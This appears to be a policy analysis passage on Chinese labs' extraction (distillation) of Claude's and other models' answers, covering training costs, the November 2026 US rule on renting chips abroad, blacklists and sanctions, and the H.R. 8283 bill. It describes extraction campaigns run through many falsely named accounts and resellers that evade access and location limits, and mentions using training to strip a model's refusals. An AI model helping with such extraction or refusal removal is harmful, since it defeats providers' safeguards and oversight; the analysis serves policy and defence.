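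The later stages of training are also a better comparison than pre-training, because a lab would use most of these answers there, and those stages use much less data. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be very reasonable. By that standard, even 160 billion tokens of Claude's answers is a lot, and he expects it could meaningfully improve a model.

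Training on the answers takes little computing power. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the same rate per token, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 72,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips. Longer texts and repeated passes over the data would raise that, but it would remain a small part of the total. A lab that can already pre-train a strong model therefore has enough computing power to train it on Claude's answers, which will be much less useful to labs that can't pre-train one.

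### How much of China's progress extraction explains

American and Chinese officials discussed extraction in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

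All three spoke anonymously, and neither side gave supporting figures. The official works for a government that wants to restrict extraction, and people close to the developers have a reason to credit the developers' own work. Only the labs could run a proper test, which would compare versions of a model trained with and without the extracted answers.

Lambert is closer to the second view. He wouldn't call extraction crucial to what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as months gained. In February, he also dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, probably the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. But Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks in July to DeepSeek, which is hard to dismiss as a side project. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these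 volumes and still holds.

Extraction seems better described as "one factor". Claude's answers have been available to paying customers in many countries, yet few developers have built a model as good as Moonshot's, so the labs' own engineering must matter a good deal. Developers who respect the terms of service wouldn't have tried extraction, which weakens the comparison. Extraction could still matter a great deal for skills such as coding, where the campaigns concentrated.

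If that is right, chip limits restrict more of what Chinese labs need than limits on model answers do. Lambert thinks that fully blocking distillation is almost impossible when labs can spread their access so widely, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. Data centres in South-East Asia were free to sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

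*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US government was already considering limits on this business in August. A scandal then drew much more attention to it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips. BIS announced the new rule four days after Huang resigned.

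The rule took effect on 19 November. Its main provision, a new section of the EAR (15 C.F.R. 744.24), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in BIS's Country Group D:5. The group contains more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

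"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, and takes the highest result. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
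|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| Nvidia B300 (the newer Blackwell generation) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Together, those chips have about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. Pre-training V3 on 757 rented H100s, just under the threshold, would have taken almost five months. A model the size of Moonshot's K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters to V3's 671 billion, would take much longer. Training on extracted answers, which requires 72,000 chip-hours, would take four days on the same 757 chips.

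The threshold is therefore low enough to make pre-training a leading model on rented chips very slow, but training on a batch of Claude's answers would stay well below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security was targeting pre-training. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the purpose as undermining these companies' ability to train advanced AI models on US chips.

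A data-centre company could try to avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. To prevent this, BIS adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five sites that each give Alibaba 300 H100s under one such system would count as 1,500. It is less clear whether the chips would be added together if Alibaba rented 300 from each of five unrelated companies and coordinated the work with its own software. Pre-training is difficult to divide this way, but a lab can generate attempts for reinforcement learning in many places at once.

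### Existing customers, exceptions and five added countries

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing a Chinese company with more than the permitted amount, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. A manufacturer can't avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

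Operators that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban, but outsiders can't yet tell how many licences BIS will grant.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example of a business that could benefit. The exception will be hard to enforce, because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, also develops large AI models, and the chips that rank videos could also train a model. A data-centre operator would have to know which of these its customer was doing.

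Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting rules. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

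Some imaginary cases show how the two requirements fit together. Each assumes that the data centre still has to import the chips.

| Case | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor to Alibaba | Yes, because of both the customer and the country |
| The same company rents Alibaba only 500 | Yes, but only because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| An American cloud company rents 2,000 H100s in Singapore to a local bank | No, if the exporter files its reports |
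| The American company rents them to ByteDance for training a model | Yes, because of the customer |
| It rents them to ByteDance only for recommending videos | No |
| A lab in Beijing sends ten million prompts to Claude on a server in Virginia | No, because the rule does not cover this |

### Why the rule follows the chip

The rule doesn't cover the last case in the table, extraction itself. BIS regulates the supply of chips to data centres, while an extractor uses a finished model on chips that the provider or its cloud company controls. Alibaba could combine the two kinds of access by collecting answers through an API and then training on them with rented chips in Johor, but the November rule would cover only the rental.

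BIS built the rule around the chip because it has taken the position in advisory opinions that using a computer remotely generally isn't an export. Shipping a chip to Malaysia plainly is an export, and BIS can attach conditions to it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule materially narrows that position without entirely overturning it. The customer's remote use is still not an export, but it is now a reason to require a licence for the hardware.

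This approach is legally safer, but it has gaps. A chip that a company buys and uses inside the United States is never exported, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule. BIS also has a weaker case for controlling chips that were already serving Chinese customers. It can treat a change in use as a new transfer that needs a licence, but where the use hasn't changed, it threatens to cut off the operator's future supply. That threat is much stronger against a company planning to expand than against one that already has all the chips it wants.

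The Remote Access Security Act would fill these gaps. The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access to a controlled item over a network, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could require a licence for the rental itself, regardless of where the data centre is or when the chips arrived.

The bill wouldn't automatically bring extraction under export control. Commerce would first have to identify a controlled item that the lab is accessing. Closed models no longer have an entry on the control list, so Commerce would have to write a new one. It might argue instead that anyone who sends Claude a prompt is remotely using the controlled chips Claude runs on. Read broadly, that argument would extend the law to ordinary users abroad, so Commerce would need a threshold or a list of prohibited users. A threshold set in TPP would work poorly against extraction.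 On the assumptions above, even Alibaba's campaign used only about 350 chips at its peak, fewer than half the number of H100s that trigger the November rule.

### Objections from industry and allies

BIS put the rule into force before taking comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. An operator with several sites might have to keep its Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, which would make its network less efficient.

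The firm also describes BIS as making "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older data-centre deals with Chinese customers. Operators have reason to worry, because they had relied on published advice that renting out computing power wasn't an export. It would be unfair to penalise them for deals that the advice allowed.

Another criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The authorship matters because BIS has the technical staff and will have to process the licences, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

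Malaysia has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects dependent on Chinese demand are now at risk. Its government has still chosen to cooperate. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia is also asking Washington to clarify the rule, investigating alleged re-exports of chips and preparing to notify 117 approved data-centre projects.

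Singapore has been polite too, but its interests clearly conflict with the rule. Garekar describes a two-tier market in which local and other non-American operators need licences to import chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, is asking for "trusted access" for such businesses. Her ministry said Singapore doesn't condone companies using its name to get around other countries' export controls. The home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiries into suspected chip offences.

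The American exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A US headquarters makes a company easier to punish, but Chinese-controlled companies can hide behind a shell company whether they rent from Amazon or a Singaporean firm. Washington also needs help from the governments of Malaysia and Singapore, which can inspect local data centres that BIS generally can't inspect without their consent. It has threatened import restrictions and tougher chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Threats may make Malaysia comply, but they are a poor way to encourage a government to volunteer information.

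The rule also fits poorly with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) policy on direct sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips going to China. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. So a Chinese company may be able to buy H200s under licence for use in China, while a data centre in Johor needs a licence to rent it the same chips.

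There is a reasonable argument that Washington should prefer Chinese developers to rent chips abroad rather than import them. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and BIS can pressure the operator, but BIS has very little control over a chip once it is in Hangzhou. The argument is weaker if nobody checks who the customers are, as was largely the case before November.

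## Blacklists, sanctions and bills in Congress

The November chip rule applies to any large Chinese customer, whether or not it has used an American model. The government uses blacklists and sanctions to penalise particular companies for their conduct. It could already use them against the labs it accuses of extraction, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any lab on that ground. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would push the government to decide whether to do so, won unanimous approval from a House committee in April but does not appear to have become law.

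### An Entity List entry

The imaginary Beijing lab bought a million answers through a reseller in Singapore. If BIS added the lab to the Entity List for every item subject to the EAR, suppliers would need a licence to send it servers, network equipment, chip-design software or even office laptops.

A listing would affect the lab less than it would a phone manufacturer. Exporters already needed a licence to send the lab the most advanced chips, because it is in China. It could keep using free research software such as PyTorch, which is outside the EAR because it is published. American cloud companies could also still offer the lab's models, since a listing restricts only what people send to a company.

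It is unclear whether the lab could lawfully keep using Claude. By the reasoning in BIS's cloud-computing opinions, a listing wouldn't make access to Claude an export, but the lab also receives Claude's answers. A supplier can usually send ordinary code to China without a licence, but would need one to send the same code to a listed company. If Claude returned a corrected program, Anthropic might be exporting software illegally, though a reply about poetry wouldn't raise this problem. BIS does not appear to have applied the list to a model's answers.

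A listing would add little to Anthropic's own rules, because Anthropic already refuses to serve the lab. It could affect the reseller more. If the answers count as software, a Singapore company that knowingly forwards them to a listed lab could be breaking American export law, and BIS could fine the company or list it too. Even so, these penalties would be a weak deterrent to a business that can reopen under another name.

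At least two of the eight accused labs are on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to model extraction. BIS added SenseTime in 2019 over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping China modernise its military. Both listings came before the extraction campaigns that Anthropic attributes to those labs.

### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

For most of its history, the Entity List restricted only the legal entities that BIS named. Suppliers could often sell to a listed company's foreign subsidiary without a licence, as long as the goods didn't go on to the parent.

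BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended a listing to any foreign company in which listed organisations own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners, so a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another is covered.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earth exports. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule took effect again on 10 November 2026.

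Anthropic's own ownership rule has a similar number in it but covers a very different group of companies.

| Company | Anthropic's rule | BIS rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List | Barred | Not covered |
| 50% owned by a listed Chinese company, 50% by a Japanese partner | Barred only if the Chinese side has control | Covered |
| 30% and 25% owned by two listed Chinese companies, 45% by Singaporean investors | Barred | Covered |
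| 40% owned by a listed Chinese company that can appoint the chief executive | Probably barred | Not automatically covered, but a warning sign for exporters |

Anthropic considers where a customer's owners are and whether they have control, while BIS considers only whether the owners are listed and how much they own. Under the written rules, a Chinese lab that BIS has never listed can therefore buy American goods through a Singapore subsidiary more easily than it can open a Claude account there.

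The rule would greatly widen the effect of listing a conglomerate. If BIS listed Alibaba's parent company for extraction, the restrictions would also reach majority-owned businesses that have nothing to do with Qwen, such as the South-East Asian shopping site Lazada. That would increase the pressure on Alibaba but also give American suppliers and allied governments more reason to object.

### Blocking a lab's property

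An order under IEEPA would be more severe because its ban on dealings with the lab would cover services, whether or not an API exports anything. Anthropic couldn't knowingly serve the lab, American cloud companies would have to end their contracts with it, and banks would stop its dollar payments passing through the United States. The Treasury also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it.

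The effect of a full blocking order would vary greatly from lab to lab. A start-up with Chinese investors and customers who pay in yuan might have almost nothing for the Treasury to freeze. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so the order would stop Americans from buying or selling them and would hurt many pension funds along with the company. The order would therefore be most powerful against Alibaba, but it would also do the most harm to American investors there. CNAS proposed a milder order that would ban only AI services to named developers. It would avoid much of that harm, but it would mostly repeat limits that American AI companies already impose.

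IEEPA would complicate an order in two ways. First, the President needs a declared emergency that fits the conduct. Executive Order 13694, a 2015 order on cyberattacks, covers significant misappropriation of trade secrets by cyber means, but to use it the government would have to explain which secrets the lab took. Second, the Berman Amendment, which Legion LegalTech relied on in its suit over the June order, might protect Americans who download a lab's published weights, if weights count as "informational materials". In that case, an IEEPA order could stop an American company from paying Moonshot but not from running a free copy of Kimi.

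### The 2022 trade-secrets law

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the President to report each year on foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The President must impose at least five penalties on each company in the report, but can waive them if that is in the national interest. The available penalties include frozen property, export restrictions and limits on American bank loans.

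The word "benefited" is useful against extraction because it could apply to a lab that bought transcripts from a vendor and never used an account itself. But the law requires the theft of a trade secret, which would be easier to argue for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers.

In a follow-up memo on extraction policy, IAPS proposes to remove this difficulty by amending the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Every foreign organisation that the government identified under the Act would automatically count as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft. This would spare officials a hard legal argument, but they would also no longer have to ask whether a particular lab took anything secret. The amendment would help bring companies under a law with mandatory penalties, whereas the Act itself leaves the choice of penalties open. Mandatory penalties seem too severe for a finding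 that might rest on a breach of terms of service.

### The White House memorandum

The White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, the administration promised to warn companies about extractors, develop best practices for defence and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it created no penalties. The memorandum also acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses, including making open-weight models.

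IAPS calls it a meaningful first step but objects that it names no specific powers and has no enforcement plan. IAPS also criticises the office for leaving out both chip exports and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS has since dealt with rented chips in its November rule. Kratsios accused Moonshot in July and three security agencies accused six companies in September, but apparently no penalties followed, so accountability is still an open question.

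A lack of legal power probably isn't the reason. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, writes that the memorandum designates foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. That designation, together with the evidence behind the September advisory, would give BIS a respectable case for an Entity List entry.

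Diplomacy is a more likely explanation, although officials have not confirmed it. The IAPS memo said that export controls would probably come up during President Trump's visit to China in May. Washington had already suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions, and blacklisting a famous Chinese company could upset the truce.

### How H.R. 8283 defines extraction

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

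The querying must also meet one of three conditions: it circumvents access controls, identity checks or geographic limits; it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid customers to use the outputs to build or improve another model. A customer who gave its real name and paid full price could therefore still commit an "attack" by breaking such terms.

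Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of queries, coordination between accounts, concentration on particular skills, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar signs to identify MiniMax. The clause is sensible, since a Chinese lab is unlikely to hand over its training records. It would also let the government reach a finding without direct evidence that the lab trained on the model's outputs.

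The definition has at least one gap, because it refers to "querying" and a lab that buys old transcripts sends no queries. The conduct Anthropic attributes to SenseTime might therefore fall outside the Act unless SenseTime directed the people who collected the transcripts.

### Which companies the Act covers

The Act covers only extraction by foreign parties from American-owned models. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft aimed at entities in China and Russia. The Act's countries of concern are those two, plus any others under US arms embargoes that the government designates.

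An "entity of concern" is a company that is based in one of those countries, has its ultimate parent there or acts under the direction of such a company. The definition also includes any foreign person, from any country, who is conducting or attempting an extraction attack. A French developer that distils GPT without permission would therefore become an entity of concern, but an American developer that did the same would not, so the definition does not cover the conduct that Musk admitted in court.

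Resellers fall under a separate definition, "fraudulent account network provider", which covers foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally provide accounts to entities of concern so that they can get around location restrictions on models. The definition exempts services that merely disguise people's locations so that they can speak freely online, which protects many VPNs.

The reference to location is narrower than Anthropic's rules. Anthropic refuses to serve a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore because of its owners, even though Singapore is a supported location. A reseller that supplied accounts only to such subsidiaries could argue that it evaded an ownership restriction, not a location restriction.

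### The assessment and the public list

After the Act became law, the government would have 180 days to assess which entities of concern had carried out extraction and which were running account networks. It would also have to identify any foreign government bodies that gave them material assistance. An official finding on this assistance would be useful because the September advisory said only "likely" and gave no names.

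The government would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List of organisations and individuals found to have conducted or directed extraction in the past year. The list would stay on a public website for up to five years. Being listed would carry no automatic legal penalty, but banks and foreign customers might still avoid a listed company, much as they avoid companies they expect to face sanctions.

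The Act would set up a confidential channel for AI companies to report extraction to the Commerce Department. Officials couldn't publish a company's confidential information without its express permission. Within 210 days, they would have to publish advice on detecting and responding to extraction.

IAPS points out that the Act does not tell officials to examine the antitrust and privacy rules that discourage AI companies from sharing information with each other, and does not clearly let Commerce pass the companies' reports to other agencies. The Act also leaves federal agencies free to use models from the labs they accuse. IAPS would forbid that, with exceptions for national security and research.

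### Listing, blocking and exemptions

The committee that manages the Entity List would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add the organisations responsible, and a majority would be enough to add them. The vote would also cover affiliates in which those organisations held 50% or more. The Act therefore has its own version of the BIS ownership rule, which would apply even if the BIS rule were not in force.

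This mandatory vote covers only extraction, or help with extraction, that took place after the government finished its assessment. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027 and officials used all the time available, they would finish the assessment on 30 June and vote by 30 July. The committee would consider at most a month of new activity, and nothing that Anthropic reported in 2026 would require a vote. BIS could still list the labs for their earlier conduct under its existing powers.

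Congress may have intended this as fair warning, so that labs that stop would escape the vote. That is a reasonable deterrent, but the text sets only one deadline. It would help if the Act also required regular votes after the first one.

The blocking power does reach earlier conduct. The President could, but would not have to, freeze the property of any entity of concern that the assessment or later reviews identified. The text invokes IEEPA but, unlike some other sanctions laws, does not waive the requirement for a declared emergency, so the President might have to declare one or rely on an existing order.

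The Act exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorised American intelligence or law-enforcement work. Another exemption lets foreigners enter the country when the UN headquarters agreement requires it. Since the Act contains no visa ban, that clause was probably copied from another sanctions bill.

People who broke a blocking order would face IEEPA's usual penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The penalties would fall mainly on those who dealt with the lab, such as an American company that kept hosting its models under contract. The order would punish the lab itself by cutting off that business.

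### Federal sanctions for breaking a contract

The most disputed part of the Act is the third condition in its definition, which lets a breach of a private contract lead to a federal sanction. Suppose the online shop that trained a small email sorter on Claude's labels is in Lyon and uses Claude under its own name. The shop is foreign, and because it never asked for the permission that Anthropic's Usage Policy requires, it has broken terms that specifically forbid this use. It could argue that sorting emails doesn't take Claude's "capabilities", but under a literal reading of the Act it might well be an attacker.

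Only official restraint would protect the shop, though no sensible official would sanction it. The Act's limits would depend on wording that a company can change whenever it likes. If Anthropic dropped its ban on training non-competing models, the shop's conduct would immediately become lawful under the Act. A broader ban by OpenAI could expose thousands of foreign customers to possible sanctions without any decision by Congress or an agency.

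Maldonado objects that terms of service differ between companies, change often and forbid some things that pose little or no security risk. She wants Congress to set a standard requiring both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

The Supreme Court was similarly reluctant when it interpreted the anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren*. Henderson and Lemley doubt whether the training clause is enforceable. If they are right, a foreign company could be sanctioned for breaking a promise that an American court would not enforce.

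The sponsors can reasonably reply that distillation can be technically identical with or without permission, so any law against extraction has to refer to the owner's permission, and terms of service are where owners set it out. In the bill's opening section, they call extraction a short cut to advanced AI for foreign adversaries and treat training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate research. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tough policies towards American adversaries, adds in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that Chinese labs use extraction to get around chip controls, and that penalties would outweigh what attackers gain.

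Comparing the two definitions case by case shows how little the contract condition adds.

| Conduct | H.R. 8283 | Maldonado's test |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing lab collects reasoning through hundreds of accounts under false names | Extraction | Extraction |
| A foreign developer collects millions of answers under its own name, against the terms | Extraction | Not extraction |
| The Lyon shop trains its email sorter | Possibly extraction | Not extraction |
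| A foreign lab distils a model with the owner's permission | Not extraction | Not extraction |

Nearly all the accusations so far involve disguised accounts or resellers, which the narrower test would cover. The main case it would miss is the developer in the second row. But that developer has given its name and accepted the terms, so the provider can easily close its account and has a much stronger contract claim than it would against an anonymous network. A threshold of scale would be another way to cover the second row and exclude the third. Congress would also have to revise the first condition, because it includes circumventing "contractual" controls and could bring ordinary breaches of contract back into scope.

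### Proof and research

Maldonado also thinks the Act requires too little evidence before the government publicly names a company. The findings would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies that compete with the accused. She proposes publishing a summary of the evidence against each named company, with classified sources protected.

The text sets no standard of proof for the attackers list and no procedure for a named company to get off it. The September advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to contain errors. These did limited damage in an advisory, but similar errors on a public list of attackers would help a company sue over its listing.

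Xiaomi has already challenged a U.S. blacklisting successfully. The Pentagon put it on a list of alleged Chinese military companies in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge blocked the designation that March because the evidence was so weak, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the company two months later.

A public summary would conflict with the AI companies' control over their confidential information. Anthropic might agree to tell Commerce how it linked 300 accounts to a lab but refuse to let DeepSeek see that explanation. Commerce could still publish the models involved, the approximate dates and volumes, and the type of evidence without revealing the mistake that exposed the lab.

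FDD Action argues that the Act protects legitimate research because it excludes distillation that the owner approves. That exclusion would not protect a university in Toronto that trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how faults pass from one model to another, unless Anthropic had approved the project. Anthropic might refuse for commercial reasons or not reply. Maldonado asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. An exemption for academic research would need limits, since Chinese labs work closely with universities, but requiring researchers to publish their methods and capping the volume would exclude the campaigns that Anthropic described.

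Maldonado also wants the government to explain its own practice. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Defense Department seeks models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could encourage officials to use training to get around a commercial model's refusals. She accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model is different from fraud. The Act wouldn't apply to American agencies, so the problem is more one of credibility than law. The government would be in an awkward position if it defended terms of service as the line between research and theft while asking suppliers to remove the terms it dislikes.

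### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026. It also adopted Huizenga's amendment, which IAPS describes as technical, to move the assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce. The change makes practical sense because Commerce already runs the Entity List. It may also have made public naming depend slightly less on diplomats who handle other matters with Beijing.

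Enforcement would be cheap by federal standards. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money.

In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole Act to a larger bill as a separate division. His text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), follows the committee's move to Commerce but otherwise keeps the original definition, including the contract condition. It also gives the blocking power to the President alone, whereas the April version had the President act through the Secretary of State.

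Congress reliably passes the annual defence bill, so it was the obvious place to add legislation at the end of the year. Three other measures on China were further along. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's version would include the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. It does not mention H.R. 8283.

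The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, has nine divisions, none of which bears the Act's name. The last one, "Other Matters", could contain some or all of the Act's provisions, but the negotiators more likely left the Act out. If the Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

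The chip measures may have been easier to agree on because they restrict American exports and don't require officials to accuse anyone. A vote on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would put pressure on the administration to name Alibaba or DeepSeek during its negotiations with Beijing, though the administration would still make the final decision on penalties.

### The October bill on guidance

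Members of both parties proposed a gentler measure in October. It would have the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop federal guidance on extraction, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). It would also bring companies together to work on cyber defence. One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that extraction rewards stealing over innovation.

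Maldonado had recommended something similar in July. She wanted NIST and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write standards for detecting extraction, limiting API abuse and tracing it to the people responsible. She argued that better defences would help whether or not sanctions worked.

The proposal overlaps with NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283, both of which call for best practices. Anthropic and OpenAI probably know more about extraction than NIST does, so they would gain little from general advice. A smaller AI company or a cloud platform that has never had to link 300 accounts to one customer could gain much more. A common standard for tracing extraction could also improve the evidence behind any later sanctions, especially if it specified how much evidence an attribution needs before the government repeats it in public.

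## Whether bans and penalties have changed what the labs do

People familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed at least two Chinese labs. One of the labs, Moonshot, reportedly began extracting from Google's and Meta's models instead. There is much less evidence that the threat of punishment has stopped anyone, partly because the US government doesn't appear to have punished a lab for extraction yet.

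A provider can protect its model through denial or deterrence. Denial makes extraction fail, for example by closing accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, but the provider has to keep up with every new method. Deterrence persuades a lab that extraction isn't worth trying. It can cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but only while the lab believes it would be caught and penalized.

### A test for deterrence

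A penalty deters a lab when

p × C > G

Suppose p is the chance of a penalty as the lab sees it, C is what the lab would lose from the penalty, and G is what it gains from extraction. The penalty deters extraction only if p is higher than G ÷ C.

Suppose extraction is worth $50 million to each of three imaginary labs, mostly in saved research costs. The domestic lab sells only in China and has no American assets, so a penalty would cost it $20 million by making equipment harder to buy. The renting lab trains on Nvidia chips it rents in other countries and would lose $300 million if a penalty cut off its access to them. The exporting lab has customers in Europe and the United States and would lose $2 billion in sales.

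| Lab | Cost of a penalty | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Lowest chance that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $20 million | $2 million | None, because even a certain penalty costs less than the gain |
| Renting | $300 million | $30 million | About 17% |
| Exporting | $2 billion | $200 million | 2.5% |

At a 10% chance, only the exporting lab would stop. The dollar figures are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the order of the labs would probably be the same with real figures.

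Denial also affects this calculation. If safeguards cut the gain by 90%, to $5 million, the renting lab would stop as well, because its expected cost of $30 million would be well above the gain. The domestic lab would still continue unless it saw at least a 25% chance of a penalty. So a modest penalty can work if extraction no longer produces much. But the gain falls by much less if a lab can get similar answers from another American company.

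The penalty for extraction should include only what a lab would lose because of it. A lab that has already lost its rented chips under the November rule can't lose them again, and it wouldn't get them back if it stopped extracting from Claude. The rule may limit what a lab can train while leaving the US government less to threaten it with. BIS could avoid this by refusing licences for labs that extract and granting some for labs that stop, but it doesn't appear to have offered that.

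State backing can also weaken deterrence. If a Chinese city covered $200 million of the renting lab's loss, the lab would bear only $100 million, and the lowest chance of that loss that would deter it would rise from 17% to 50%. A state could also punish a lab for refusing to extract. There is little public evidence that Beijing has done either in these campaigns. Without either, a private lab and a state-owned one with the same customers and chips would have about the same amount to lose.

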